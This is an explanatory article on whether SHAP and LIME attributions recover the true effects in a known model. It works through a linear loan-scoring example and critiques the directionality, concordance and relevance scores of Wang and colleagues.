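# Directionality, concordance and relevance: testing SHAP and LIME explanations against a known model

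## SHAP, LIME and a worked loan example

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by assigning each input feature a number that expresses how the feature bears on that output. If a bank's model computes a score for a loan applicant, for example, an attribution method assigns a number to the applicant's income, debt and each of the other inputs. The two best-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), introduced by Lundberg and Lee in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Both work on a finished model and, in their general form, need only its outputs, so a user can apply them to a neural network or a forest of decision trees without looking inside it.

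It is harder to check whether the numbers are right, since people mostly use these methods when they cannot read the model themselves. One remedy is simulation, in which a researcher writes down a rule, generates data from it, trains a model on the data, runs the explainer on the model and compares the explainer's numbers with the rule. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*. In the first version, from August 2024, they scored SHAP and LIME on directionality, concordance and relevance. By March 2026 they had replaced those scores with two others in a revised version. What such scores measure depends on what SHAP and LIME compute, and the two methods compute different things.

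### The loan score

Suppose a bank scores its applicants with this formula:

score = 3 × income − 2 × debt + 1 × credit history + 0 × age

Each feature is measured in standard deviations from the average applicant, so all four means and the average score are zero. Suppose also that the features are independent, so knowing someone's debt reveals nothing about their income. One applicant earns a little less than average (−0.5), owes less than most (−1), has a very long credit history (2.5) and is fairly old (1.5). Their score is −1.5 + 2 + 2.5 + 0 = 3, which is 3 above average.

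This formula makes a good test case because it is short enough for anyone to check the explainer's numbers by hand.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 to divide a payoff among players who earn it together, when a player may contribute more to one team than to another. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) describes how the rule applies to prediction, with the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff.

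A coalition is any subset S of the features. Its worth, v(S), is the model's expected output given only the applicant's values for the features in S. This is the average prediction for the empty coalition, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value, and the applicant's own prediction when S contains every feature. Most models cannot run with missing values, so the usual procedure for other coalitions keeps the applicant's values for the features in S and copies the rest from a row of background data (often the training set). It runs the model on this combined input, repeats the process with many more rows and averages the outputs.

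Take the coalition that contains only debt. The applicant's debt adds −2 × −1 = 2 to the score and the other three features average out to zero, so the coalition is worth 2. Let income join, and the worth falls to 0.5. Income has therefore contributed −1.5 to this coalition. The SHAP value of a feature j is a weighted average of such differences, taken over every coalition that lacks j:

SHAP value of j = sum over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

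Here d is the number of features and |S| is the number of features in the coalition. The factorials count the orders in which the features can join one at a time. If every order is equally likely, the weight on S is the probability that exactly the members of S join before j. With the four loan features, the empty coalition and the coalition of all three other features each get a weight of 1/4, and the six remaining coalitions get 1/12 each.

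The averaging matters when features interact. Suppose the score were income multiplied by credit history, and an applicant had an income of 2 and a credit history of 3. Knowing only the income gives an expected score of 2 × 0 = 0, and knowing only the credit history also gives 0. Knowing both gives 6. Whichever feature is added second gets the whole 6, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 3.

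For any model, the SHAP values of one prediction sum to that prediction minus the average prediction. When features join one at a time, in any order, the changes in the prediction sum to this difference. SHAP averages each feature's changes over all the orders, which leaves the total the same. Aas and colleagues count this property among SHAP's advantages over LIME, which does not guarantee it.

The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with the number of features. Four features form 16 coalitions, ten form 1,024 and twenty form more than a million. Shapley values also solve a weighted least-squares problem over the coalitions. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose approximation that Lundberg and Lee proposed, solves that problem on a sample of the coalitions.

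### SHAP values of a linear model

For a linear model with independent features all this machinery collapses into a short formula, and Aas and colleagues give the proof. Write the model as an intercept plus a sum of coefficients times feature values. The worth of a coalition S then has a simple form:

v(S) = intercept + (coefficient × applicant's value, summed over features in S) + (coefficient × mean, summed over features outside S)

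When feature j joins, its term moves from the second sum to the first. Its mean drops out, the applicant's own value comes in, and nothing else changes. The difference is coefficient × (value − mean), and S does not appear in it. Every coalition yields the same difference, the weights sum to one, and so:

SHAP value of j = coefficient of j × (applicant's value of j − mean of j)

For the loan applicant, this gives 3 × −0.5 = −1.5 for income, −2 × −1 = 2 for debt, 1 × 2.5 = 2.5 for credit history and 0 × 1.5 = 0 for age. The four values sum to 3, the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. The base value is the intercept plus the sum of each coefficient times its feature's mean. Lundberg and Lee state the same formula as a corollary but give the base value as the intercept alone, which is correct only when the other terms sum to zero, as they do in the loan example.

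The mean in the formula comes from the background data, so a SHAP value is always relative to a comparison group. If the bank swapped its background data for a group of poorer applicants whose income averages −1, the same applicant, under the same scoring formula, would get an income value of 3 × (−0.5 + 1) = +1.5 instead of −1.5. Both values are correct, because the applicant earns less than the average customer but more than the average member of the poorer group.

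The independence of the features also matters. If older applicants tend to earn more, then knowing an applicant's age changes the income we expect them to have. If v(S) is defined as a conditional expectation, age would then get some of the credit even though its coefficient is zero. Kernel SHAP avoids this by drawing the fill-in values without regard to the features already fixed. For a linear model, the short formula therefore still describes Kernel SHAP's output when features are correlated, but the hybrid applicants it averages over may be very unlikely to exist. Aas and colleagues consider this a serious fault and warn that strong dependence can make the explanations very wrong, even for a linear model.

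### How LIME fits a local model

LIME instead starts from the idea that a complicated model may curve and jump across the whole range of applicants but still be roughly linear near a given applicant. If so, a simple linear model fitted near that applicant can approximate the complicated one there. For a table of numerical features, the procedure is as follows.

1. Generate perturbed samples, meaning artificial applicants whose feature values differ from those of the real one. The default is 5,000.
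2. Run the black box on each of them and record its output.
3. Weight each sample by its closeness to the real applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues use the kernel exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ the kernel width. A sample at distance zero gets a weight of 1, and the weight decays as the distance grows.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted samples. The coefficients of that model are the explanation.

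The last step fits a ridge regression, which minimises the weighted sum of squared differences between the black box's outputs and the linear model's, plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty shrinks the coefficients towards zero but generally doesn't make any of them exactly zero. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found that with the default settings of λ = 1 and 5,000 samples, the result is practically indistinguishable from ordinary least squares, provided that the kernel is reasonably wide. In their test, they began to see shrinkage when they raised λ to 1,000.

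The loan score is linear, so every perturbed sample lies on the same plane, and a fit with a negligible penalty returns the plane's coefficients of 3, −2, 1 and 0. We call this fit the ideal LIME. With a nonlinear model, there is no guaranteed answer, because the fitted slope depends on where the samples fall and how fast the weights decay. The sampling is also less local than the method's name suggests. According to the LIME package's documentation, continuous features are sampled around the mean of the data by default, and users have to turn on an option to centre the samples on the instance.

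### What discretization does to LIME

The ideal LIME also assumes that the user has turned off binning. By default, the package first cuts each continuous feature into quartiles, four bins that each hold a quarter of the data. The linear model then receives a 1 if a perturbed sample's income falls in the same bin as the real applicant's and a 0 if it does not. The income coefficient therefore estimates the effect of being in that bin rather than a slope. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations in terms people can read, and "income in the second quartile" is arguably easier to understand than a slope.

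Garreau and von Luxburg showed that, for a wide kernel and many samples, LIME's coefficient for a feature equals 4/3 × (the model's average output when that feature is in the applicant's bin − its overall average output). Multiplying by 4/3 makes this the difference between the average output for the applicant's bin and the average for the other three bins.

If we assume that each feature in the loan example follows a normal curve, the applicant's income is in the second quartile, where incomes average about −0.32. Debt is in the bottom quartile, averaging about −1.27, and credit history is in the top quartile, averaging about 1.27. The default LIME coefficients are then about −1.3 for income, 3.4 for debt, 1.7 for credit history and 0 for age. The actual numbers would differ a little because the package draws its samples from an approximation to each bin. An applicant with a credit history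 of 0.8 would get the same credit history coefficient of 1.7 as this applicant, whose credit history is 2.5, because both values are in the top quartile.

These coefficients have the same signs as the SHAP values, negative for income and positive for debt. These are the reverse of the signs in the scoring formula. Garreau and von Luxburg describe LIME's explanations of a linear function as proportional to the function's coefficients. This is true for each feature separately, but the factor of proportionality depends on the bin and is negative when the bin lies below average. In an earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), they remark that with discretization "we lose the obvious link with the gradient".

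Discretization also makes LIME less local. The kernel counts the features on which a sample and the applicant fall in different bins, rather than measuring how far apart they are. The package documentation gives the default kernel width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, while Garreau and von Luxburg report the square root of 0.75 times that number. Under Garreau and von Luxburg's weighting formula, a sample that falls in a different bin from the applicant on every feature still gets about 41% of the maximum weight with the first width and 51% with the second.

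*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) shows the consequence with a model whose output is twice the square of the second feature when the first feature is positive, and minus that square otherwise. If the second feature is 2, the output is 8 on one side of the boundary and −4 on the other. Away from the boundary, a small change in the first feature doesn't change the output, so its slope there is zero. Yet SHAP and default LIME both give that feature an attribution of constant size, however far the input is from the boundary. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues therefore group default LIME for tabular data with SHAP, as methods that measure the effect of removing a feature and putting it back, rather than with methods that fit a local line.

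### A contribution and a slope

Leave the default aside and compare SHAP with the ideal LIME on the one applicant.

| Feature | Coefficient in the score | Applicant's value | SHAP value | Ideal LIME coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Debt | −2 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Credit history | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Age | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are both exactly right, but they differ in nearly every respect because they measure different quantities. Income has a negative SHAP value, meaning it lowers the score, but its LIME coefficient is positive and the largest in that column. The largest SHAP value is for credit history.

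A SHAP value for income is the contribution to the gap between the applicant's score and the average score that comes from their having this income instead of an average one. The applicant earns less than average and income counts in favour of a loan, so their income lowers their score by 1.5 points. Someone who wants to know why the score came out at 3 needs this contribution. An undiscretized LIME coefficient approximates a slope, which is how fast the score would change if the income changed. One more unit of income would add 3 points to any applicant's score, so the slope is more useful to someone thinking of asking for a raise before applying.

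In a linear model, dividing a feature's SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean gives the slope (−1.5 / −0.5 = 3). This fails for an applicant exactly at the mean, where every contribution is zero whatever the slope. The conversion is also unreliable for nonlinear models. In the multiplied score from earlier, income and credit history each contributed 3, but the slopes were 3 for income and 2 for credit history.

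Aas and colleagues also hold that SHAP and LIME explain different things, but they describe the difference in another way. For a person's predicted probability of crashing a car, they say SHAP explains the gap from the average over everyone with a driving licence, while LIME explains the gap from the average over similar people. Their description of LIME fits the idea behind the method better than its default for tables, where fairly dissimilar people have a large influence, as the kernel weights show.

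### From the true rule to the explainer

So far the explainer has worked directly on a known formula. In research, it runs on a trained model instead. Some real-world process, the ground-truth model G, generates the outcomes. A machine-learning algorithm fits a trained model, M, to examples of what G produced, and the explainer then runs on M. Wang and colleagues point out that it can never run on G in practice, because nobody can observe G, and anyone who could would not need M.

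An explanation can therefore differ from G for two reasons. The first is that M may not have learned G. If income and credit history rose and fell together in the bank's records, a model with a coefficient of 2 on each would predict almost as well as the true rule with 3 and 1, and a flawless explainer would report M's coefficients, not G's. The second is that M may match G, but the explainer may report something other than what the reader is looking for. For example, a reader may take the applicant's SHAP value of −1.5 to mean that income hurts one's chances, which is not what SHAP measures. The loan example isolates the second reason because M and G are the same formula.

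In a simulation, the researcher writes G and therefore knows how each feature affects the outcome. For their 2024 scores, Wang and colleagues compared an explainer's numbers with the marginal effects in G, which they treated as the correct answers. A feature's marginal effect is how much the outcome changes per unit change in that feature. In a linear model with unrelated features, it is the coefficient. Directionality measures whether features that raise the outcome get positive numbers and features that lower it get negative ones. Concordance measures whether the numbers rank the features in the same order as their marginal effects. Relevance measures whether the k features with the largest numbers, ignoring sign, are the k with the largest effects. Wang and colleagues added relevance because a researcher with dozens of features may only want to know which few matter most.

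## What an attribution is supposed to match

To grade an explanation, a researcher needs a second set of numbers to compare it with, and even the small loan example offers four. Suppose a learning algorithm, working from the bank's records, arrives at the trained model M mentioned earlier, with coefficients of 2 for both income and credit history where the true rule G has 3 and 1. M and G agree on debt (−2) and age (0). For the same applicant, the candidates are:

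| Feature | Coefficient in M | Local contribution in M | Marginal effect in G | SHAP value computed on G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | −1 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Debt | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Credit history | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Age | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A local contribution is the coefficient times the applicant's value. Because every mean is zero, an error-free Kernel SHAP run on M returns the same numbers, so SHAP is perfect by this column. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023) graded explainers against this kind of target in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, taking it from the additive terms of the models they had trained. The same four numbers have the wrong sign for income and debt when compared with the marginal effects in G, which are the target of the 2024 scores. They have the right signs and order when compared with the SHAP values computed on G, and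 only some of the sizes are off. Wang and colleagues adopted this last kind of comparison for the ranking score in their revised version.

An ideal LIME run on M would return 2, −2, 2 and 0. These values match M's coefficients exactly and have the same signs as G's marginal effects, but their magnitudes are equal for income, debt and credit history, whereas income matters most in G.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

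Most researchers call an explanation faithful when it describes the trained model correctly. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks (models whose input is points joined by links, such as a molecule), uses the word to mean how well an explanation characterises the model's working. A common test, which has many variants, overwrites the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how much the model's output or accuracy changes. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) object in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that the concept of faithfulness is not well defined. But researchers can run such tests without knowing how the data were generated.

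Wang and colleagues use "faithfulness" differently, defining it in a footnote to the 2024 version as agreement with the ground truth. A reader who misses the footnote could easily take a low score to mean that SHAP misrepresents the model. The revised text mostly uses "alignment" instead, but "faithfulness" still appears in a few places with the footnote's meaning. It is clearer to use "model faithfulness" for agreement between an explanation and M, and "data alignment" for agreement between G and an explanation of M. In the table, SHAP has perfect model faithfulness, regardless of its data alignment.

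Wang and colleagues chose data alignment because applied researchers were treating SHAP and LIME explanations as evidence about customers and markets, and nobody had checked whether that was safe. Computer scientists had already studied at length whether the two methods describe models well. The revised text calls a correct sign and a correct ranking "minimal validity conditions" for using explanations as evidence in this way. That seems a fair test of the practice, though it is a harsher test of SHAP and LIME themselves, which, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, were built to explain models.

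### How business researchers read the numbers

For the 2024 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42% clearly drew conclusions about the data from the explanations and that another 15% were ambiguously worded. In the revised version, which covers 181 papers, the share that clearly drew such conclusions is 42.5% overall and 16.1% in leading journals, meaning those on the UTD 24 or FT50 lists or published by the professional society INFORMS.

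The overall figure of 42.5% therefore combines two very different rates. The leading journals supplied 56 of the 181 papers, and their rate of 16.1% corresponds to 9 papers. Among the other 125 papers, the count is about 68, or 54%. A sample with more papers from leading journals would have given a lower overall figure. Wang and colleagues also collected most of the sample by screening search results until they had 150 papers, rather than by drawing at random, so 42.5% is at best a rough guide to the field.

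Human coders and a language model, GPT-5.2, both labelled the papers for the revised review, and the team re-examined the disagreements by hand. A paper could count as misuse only if it neither limited its claims to the model nor warned against reading them more widely. The language model also had to find quotations that made claims about the real outcome and quotations that derived managerial advice from the explanations. The claims didn't need causal language, so "X is associated with higher Y" was enough if Y meant the real outcome. One printed criterion can't be right as it stands, because it requires a severity rating of 4 and the scale in the printed prompt stops at 3.

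The 2024 scores are based on the claims in these papers. Directionality tests the claim that a feature with a positive SHAP value raises the real outcome, concordance tests claims about which features matter more to that outcome, and relevance at k tests the selection of a few features as the ones that matter. In the revised text, Wang and colleagues sort the claims into only two kinds, direction and strength. They found direction claims in 75.4% of the papers and strength claims in 97.8%, but these figures include papers whose claims were only about the model.

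Their examples of the problem include a paper that treated SHAP values as evidence of which smartphone features customers prefer and another that used them to find what satisfies hotel guests. Such conclusions are safe only if M resembles G and readers interpret the explainer's number correctly.

### When the model has learned another rule

M can predict very well without using G's rule. Suppose M is the earlier model with coefficients of 2 and 2 in place of 3 and 1, and the correlation between income and credit history is 0.9. M's score then differs from the true one by credit history minus income. The mean square of this difference is 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, while the variance of the true score is 19.4, so M reproduces about 99% of the variation. A training method that penalises large coefficients could even produce M instead of G's rule, because 2² + 2² is less than 3² + 1². M would give the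 applicant in the table a score of 6 instead of 3, but people with a low income and a very long credit history would be very rare in such data.

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer raised this problem for graph neural networks in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). Researchers in that field often plant a pattern in artificial graphs, let it determine the label, train a network and check whether the explainer finds the pattern. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) summarises the pitfalls of this method, including redundant evidence. If a graph has several patterns that would each justify the label, the network may rely on any of them, and an explainer that correctly identifies the one in use scores poorly when the researcher compares its output with a different pattern. Rahnama and colleagues cite the 2021 paper for the broader point that the model may not have learned the relationship the researcher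 planted.

Wang and colleagues largely accept this. They treat high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for data alignment, because an inaccurate M has certainly missed something in G, while an accurate one may still have found a different rule. When equally accurate models (a Rashomon set) give different explanations, they attribute the misalignment in their revised text to data that can't single out one rule, rather than to the explainer.

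A score against G therefore measures the combined performance of the data, the training algorithm and the explainer. This is the right measure for a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about customers from SHAP values, because a fault in any of the three could mislead them. It is less useful to someone choosing between SHAP and LIME as tools for inspecting a model. Rahnama and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the target from M, which limits them to models simple enough to read.

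### Direct and total effects

G may also contain features that influence one another. In the simulated loan data of the 2024 version, a formula links being married with having a cosigner, a second person who promises to repay the loan. In an invented example, marriage adds 1 point to an applicant's score, a cosigner adds 1.5, and married applicants are 60 percentage points more likely to have a cosigner.

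With the cosigner held fixed, marriage is worth 1 point. This is its direct effect, or in calculus terms the partial derivative of the score. If the cosigner is free to follow from the marriage, the expected gain is larger:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of marriage on having a cosigner × effect of a cosigner) = 1 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.9

The cosigner has a larger direct effect than marriage (1.5 against 1) but a smaller total effect (1.5 against 1.9). A feature's direct and total effects can also differ in sign. If marriage had a direct effect of −0.5, its total effect would be +0.4.

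It isn't entirely clear which effect Wang and colleagues (2024) scored against. In the main text they assign the total derivative to features that depend on others, which here would mean the cosigner, but in footnote 9 they assign it to features that influence others, which would mean marriage. The footnote must be correct, because acquiring a cosigner does not make anyone married, so the cosigner's total effect is just its direct effect. Their stated order of importance for the loan features also differs from the order that follows from their equation (1), and it omits utilization. This slip would affect the concordance and relevance results only if their code took the order from the list rather than the equation.

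Total effects are also an odd target for these explainers. M receives marriage and cosigner as separate inputs, so an M that had learned G perfectly would give marriage a coefficient of 1. Standard SHAP and LIME don't use the fact that one input drives the other, so they could produce the total effect of 1.9 only by accident. Causal variants of SHAP do carry a change in one feature through to the features it influences. But as *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes, they rely on an assumed causal graph, which a researcher looking for the causes usually doesn't have.

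The revised sign score uses direct effects rather than total effects, since it changes one feature and holds all the others fixed. The choice makes a large difference in that version's demonstration data, which simulate whether people download an app. Tech savviness has the second-largest direct effect in the rule, 1.2 per standard deviation, and privacy concern has an effect of −2. But Wang and colleagues generate privacy concern partly from tech savviness, and the two have a correlation of about 0.63. A person who is one standard deviation more tech-savvy therefore gains 1.2 points directly and loses about 0.63 × 2 = 1.26 through greater concern about privacy, which leaves a total effect of roughly −0.06.

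### Suppressor variables

A person's weight can be calculated from two measurements, their weight with clothes on and the weight of the clothes. If heavy people wear no heavier clothes than light people, the weight of the clothes is useless on its own, but subtracting it from the clothed weight gives the exact answer. Statisticians call a feature like this a suppressor variable because it has no association with the outcome but improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature.

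Wilming and colleagues restate a 2014 example from Haufe and colleagues. The outcome z is either −1 or 1. The first feature is z plus noise, and the second is the noise alone. The model "first feature minus second feature" predicts z perfectly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the second feature, a suppressor, gets a weight of the same size as the only feature that carries any information about z.

Wilming and colleagues then derive the attributions that various explainers give in a more general case, where the noise in the two features has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. In the best possible classifier, the suppressor's weight is −c × s₁/s₂ times the informative feature's weight. SHAP with independently drawn fill-in values multiplies each weight by the feature's value, and LIME roughly reproduces the weights, so both give the suppressor a non-zero attribution whenever c is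 not zero. In one illustration, they use a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, which makes the ratio about −1.01, so the suppressor looks slightly more important than the informative feature. They report that in other settings its weight can be more than twice as large as the informative feature's, so keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't reliably exclude it.

Whether it is an error to give the suppressor importance depends on what the attribution is supposed to match. The attribution describes M correctly, because M uses the suppressor. But SHAP and LIME fail the standard that Wilming and colleagues propose, under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They also fail as a guide to action. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that changing a suppressor may have no effect on the real outcome. For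 example, wearing a thinner coat doesn't change a person's body weight.

Some methods do give the suppressor an attribution of zero. The simplest uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output as the attribution. In the example, the output equals z and the noise is unrelated to z, so their covariance is zero. Brain researchers use this correction, for instance in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, where the features are connections between brain regions. But by the same standard, tech savviness in the app data would be practically irrelevant even though the rule gives it a large coefficient, because its association with the download score is close to zero.

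In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), several methods failed to dismiss the suppressors in simulated data, but the paper describes how much suppressors distort explanations of real data as hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields. It recommends simulations that imitate data from the relevant field. Wilming and colleagues add that real suppressors will rarely be perfectly unrelated to the outcome, and that it is unclear how much importance a weakly related suppressor should receive.

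### True to the model or true to the data

Part of this disagreement comes from how SHAP fills in values for unknown features. Kernel SHAP draws them without regard to the known features, which produces interventional SHAP values, while using conditional expectations produces observational ones. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the interventional values as true to the model and the observational values as true to the data.

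The loan applicant shows the difference between observational and interventional values. We keep the original scoring formula but now assume that income and age follow normal curves with a correlation of 0.5. The applicant's income is −0.5 and their age is 1.5. Knowing only the age, we would expect an income of 0.75, which would contribute 3 × 0.75 = 2.25. Once income is known, age adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can become known, the observational values are (2.25 + 0)/2 = 1.125 for age and (−1.5 − 3.75)/2 = −2.625 for income. They sum to −1.5, as they must. The interventional values are 0 for age and −1.5 for income.

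Those who favour interventional values object that age should get nothing, because the formula ignores it. Sundararajan and Najmi showed in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) that the same prediction can have several different Shapley values, depending on how one uses the model and the data. According to Chen and colleagues, Sundararajan and Najmi also proposed the Dummy axiom, which requires that a feature that can't change the model's output receive zero. Observational values violate this axiom. Those who favour observational values reply that interventional values depend on unrealistic hybrid applicants, the problem that worried Aas and colleagues.

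Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the use. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change to satisfy the bank's model, so the explanation should include only the features the model uses. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when they ranked the features by interventional values. However, the test favors these values by construction, because in a model that is linear in the log odds, an interventional value is exactly the amount by which the log odds change when the feature is set to its mean.

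They support observational values with an example about finding genes. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to exactly zero and tends to keep only a few features from any correlated group. Ranking the genes by observational values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. Presumably the lasso had dropped some of the 40 in favour of correlated genes, and the observational values gave some of the credit back to the dropped genes.

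That advantage depends on M being wrong in a particular way. In the loan example M was right, and the observational value gave age a contribution of 1.125 that G does not support. Being "true to the data" therefore means respecting its correlations, which may bring the explanation closer to G's marginal effects or take it further away. Observational values do not deal with suppressors either. In the example of Wilming and colleagues, the noise feature would get half the difference between z and the best guess of z from the first feature alone, which is zero only when that guess is exact.

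Chen and colleagues also found that changing the model worked about as well as changing the explainer. They replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated features. The elastic net's interventional values also recovered more of the true genes than the lasso's. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating what the observational values needed took six hours. For someone interested in G, this suggests working on M first.

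The disagreement was still open in 2026. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, reports that recent work has found limitations in Shapley-based attributions, including sensitivity to correlated features and violations of intuitive causal relevance. *ExplainerPFN* treats the choice between being true to the model and being true to the data as a matter of design in general. In its own setting, only being true to the data is possible, because the method estimates feature importance from the data and a model's predictions and cannot query the model.

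In a robustness check for the revised version of their paper, Wang and colleagues vary the number of background rows they supply to SHAP from 500 to 2,000, which suggests that they used interventional values. If so, they took the version of SHAP that Chen and colleagues recommend for explaining a model and tested how well it explains the data, which is an unusual way to combine the two sides of the debate. A business researcher who follows the standard procedure is also likely to get this version.

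## Directionality: whether the sign is right

People tend to read a positive attribution as meaning that the feature raises the outcome, and a negative one as meaning that it lowers it. Directionality measures how often this reading is correct. Wang and colleagues compute it for one feature at a time by comparing the sign of the feature's attribution with the sign of its marginal effect in G across a set of test instances. In their loan simulation, the test instances were 100 randomly chosen applicants.

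### The formula and its thresholds

Write β for a feature's marginal effect and e for its attribution in one instance. The 2024 version has one rule for features with a noticeable effect and another for the rest:

If |β| > 0.01: directionality = share of instances in which e has the same sign as β

Otherwise: directionality = share of instances in which 0 < |e| < 0.01

A feature with no effect has no sign to match, so the second rule requires an attribution close to zero. As printed, though, the rule uses the open interval (0, 0.01), which excludes zero. The simulated loan data include the applicant's sex, with a coefficient of exactly zero. An explainer that correctly gave sex an attribution of 0 for every applicant would score 0 on that feature, while one that always gave it 0.005 would score 1.

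This is presumably a slip, and the sign score in the revised version only requires a number below the threshold. The slip probably had little effect on the loan results, because those experiments explained neural networks, which rarely leave an input completely unused. It could matter for decision trees, since SHAP gives exactly 0 to a feature that no tree uses.

A fixed threshold of 0.01 also makes the score depend on units. Income in the loan example has a coefficient of 3 per standard deviation. If a standard deviation is $20,000 and the bank records income in dollars, the coefficient becomes 0.00015, and the formula treats income as having no effect. The SHAP values are the same in either unit, so nearly all of them would be too large to pass. Age in Wang and colleagues' own loan model has a coefficient of 0.0005. If that is per year, an exact SHAP value passes only for applicants within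 20 years of the mean age.

### Scoring the loan applicant

The applicant from the earlier example has an income of −0.5, a debt of −1, a credit history of 2.5 and an age of 1.5. The explainers again run directly on the true formula.

| Feature | Marginal effect | SHAP value | Sign right? | Ideal LIME | Sign right? | Default LIME | Sign right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | −1.5 | no | 3 | yes | −1.3 | no |
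| Debt | −2 | 2 | no | −2 | yes | 3.4 | no |
| Credit history | 1 | 2.5 | yes | 1 | yes | 1.7 | yes |
| Age | 0 | 0 | if zero is allowed | 0 | if zero is allowed | 0 | if zero is allowed |

SHAP fails the directionality test on the two most important features, even though every number in its column is exact. An applicant with the opposite values (an income of 0.5, a debt of 1 and a credit history of −2.5) has SHAP values of 1.5, −2 and −2.5, so income and debt pass and credit history fails. Across the two applicants, each of these three features passes once and fails once.

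### Why exact SHAP values score about one half

The same thing happens in any linear model. The SHAP value is β × (value − mean), so it has the sign of β only when the applicant is above the mean on that feature. Wang and colleagues derive this sign flip from the same formula and conclude that SHAP values generally can't reveal the signs of marginal effects.

The directionality of an exact SHAP explanation is therefore the share of people above the mean. For a feature with a symmetric distribution, that share is one half, though in a sample of 100 applicants chance would usually put the score between 0.4 and 0.6. Skewed features score higher or lower for reasons unrelated to the explainer. If the logarithm of income follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, only about 34% of people earn more than the mean, so income scores 0.34.

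For a yes/no feature coded as 1 and 0, the mean is the share of people who have it. Only those people are above the mean, so the feature's score is that share. If 20% of applicants have a cosigner, "has a cosigner" scores 0.2. If the bank records "has no cosigner" instead, the coefficient changes sign, each applicant's SHAP value stays the same, and the score rises to 0.8.

The choice of background data also affects directionality, because it supplies the mean. If an analyst compares every applicant with an imaginary one who has the lowest value on every feature, nearly all the applicants are above the comparison point, and SHAP gets nearly perfect directionality even though the model and the explainer haven't changed.

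Default LIME has a similar problem because its binned coefficients have the opposite sign to β when the applicant's quartile lies below the mean. For a symmetric feature, this happens in the lower two quartiles, so the expected score is again one half.

A low score on raw SHAP values does count against some of the claims researchers make. One prototypical claim that Wang and colleagues list in the revised text is that a positive SHAP value indicates a "facilitative effect" on the outcome. Someone who applied this rule to symmetric features would be wrong half the time, even with a perfect model. The list also includes recommending features with a positive mean SHAP value. In a linear model, the mean SHAP value over the background data is zero. Over a separate test set, it is β times the difference between the two sets' means, so its sign depends on which people happened to be in each set.

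However, we can learn almost nothing from the score about the explainer or the trained model. If M had learned every coefficient with the wrong sign, its exact SHAP values would match G's signs for everyone below the mean instead of everyone above it, and a feature with a symmetric distribution would still score one half. Wang and colleagues found that raw SHAP did no better on directionality than a random explainer, which draws its attributions from a normal distribution. Exact SHAP values for a perfectly learned linear model would produce much the same result.

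SHAP's errors also aren't random, because anyone who knows whether the applicant is above or below the mean can predict them. A reader who sees a SHAP value of −1.5 for income and knows that the applicant earns less than average can infer that higher income raises the score.

### Dividing by the distance from the mean

Wang and colleagues turn that inference into a formula, which they call the normalized SHAP value:

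normalized SHAP value = SHAP value / (applicant's value − mean in the training data)

As in the earlier example, this gives 3 for the loan applicant's income. It also gives 2 / −1 = −2 for debt and 2.5 / 2.5 = 1 for credit history, so all three features now pass.

Wang and colleagues write that they know of no earlier use of this adjustment, but DeepLIFT, a method for explaining neural networks, uses a similar one. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which attributes the difference between an output and a reference output to differences between the input and a reference input. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) describes its "multiplier", which is a contribution divided by the difference from the reference, and likens it to a partial derivative over a finite distance.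 Normalized SHAP makes the same division, with the average applicant as the reference.

The division magnifies any error in the SHAP value when the feature is close to its mean. Suppose someone's income is 0.01 above average and their exact SHAP value is 0.03. Dividing by 0.01 gives 3. If the estimate is too low by 0.05, the SHAP value becomes −0.02 and the normalized value −2. The error has grown from 0.05 to 5, and the sign is wrong.

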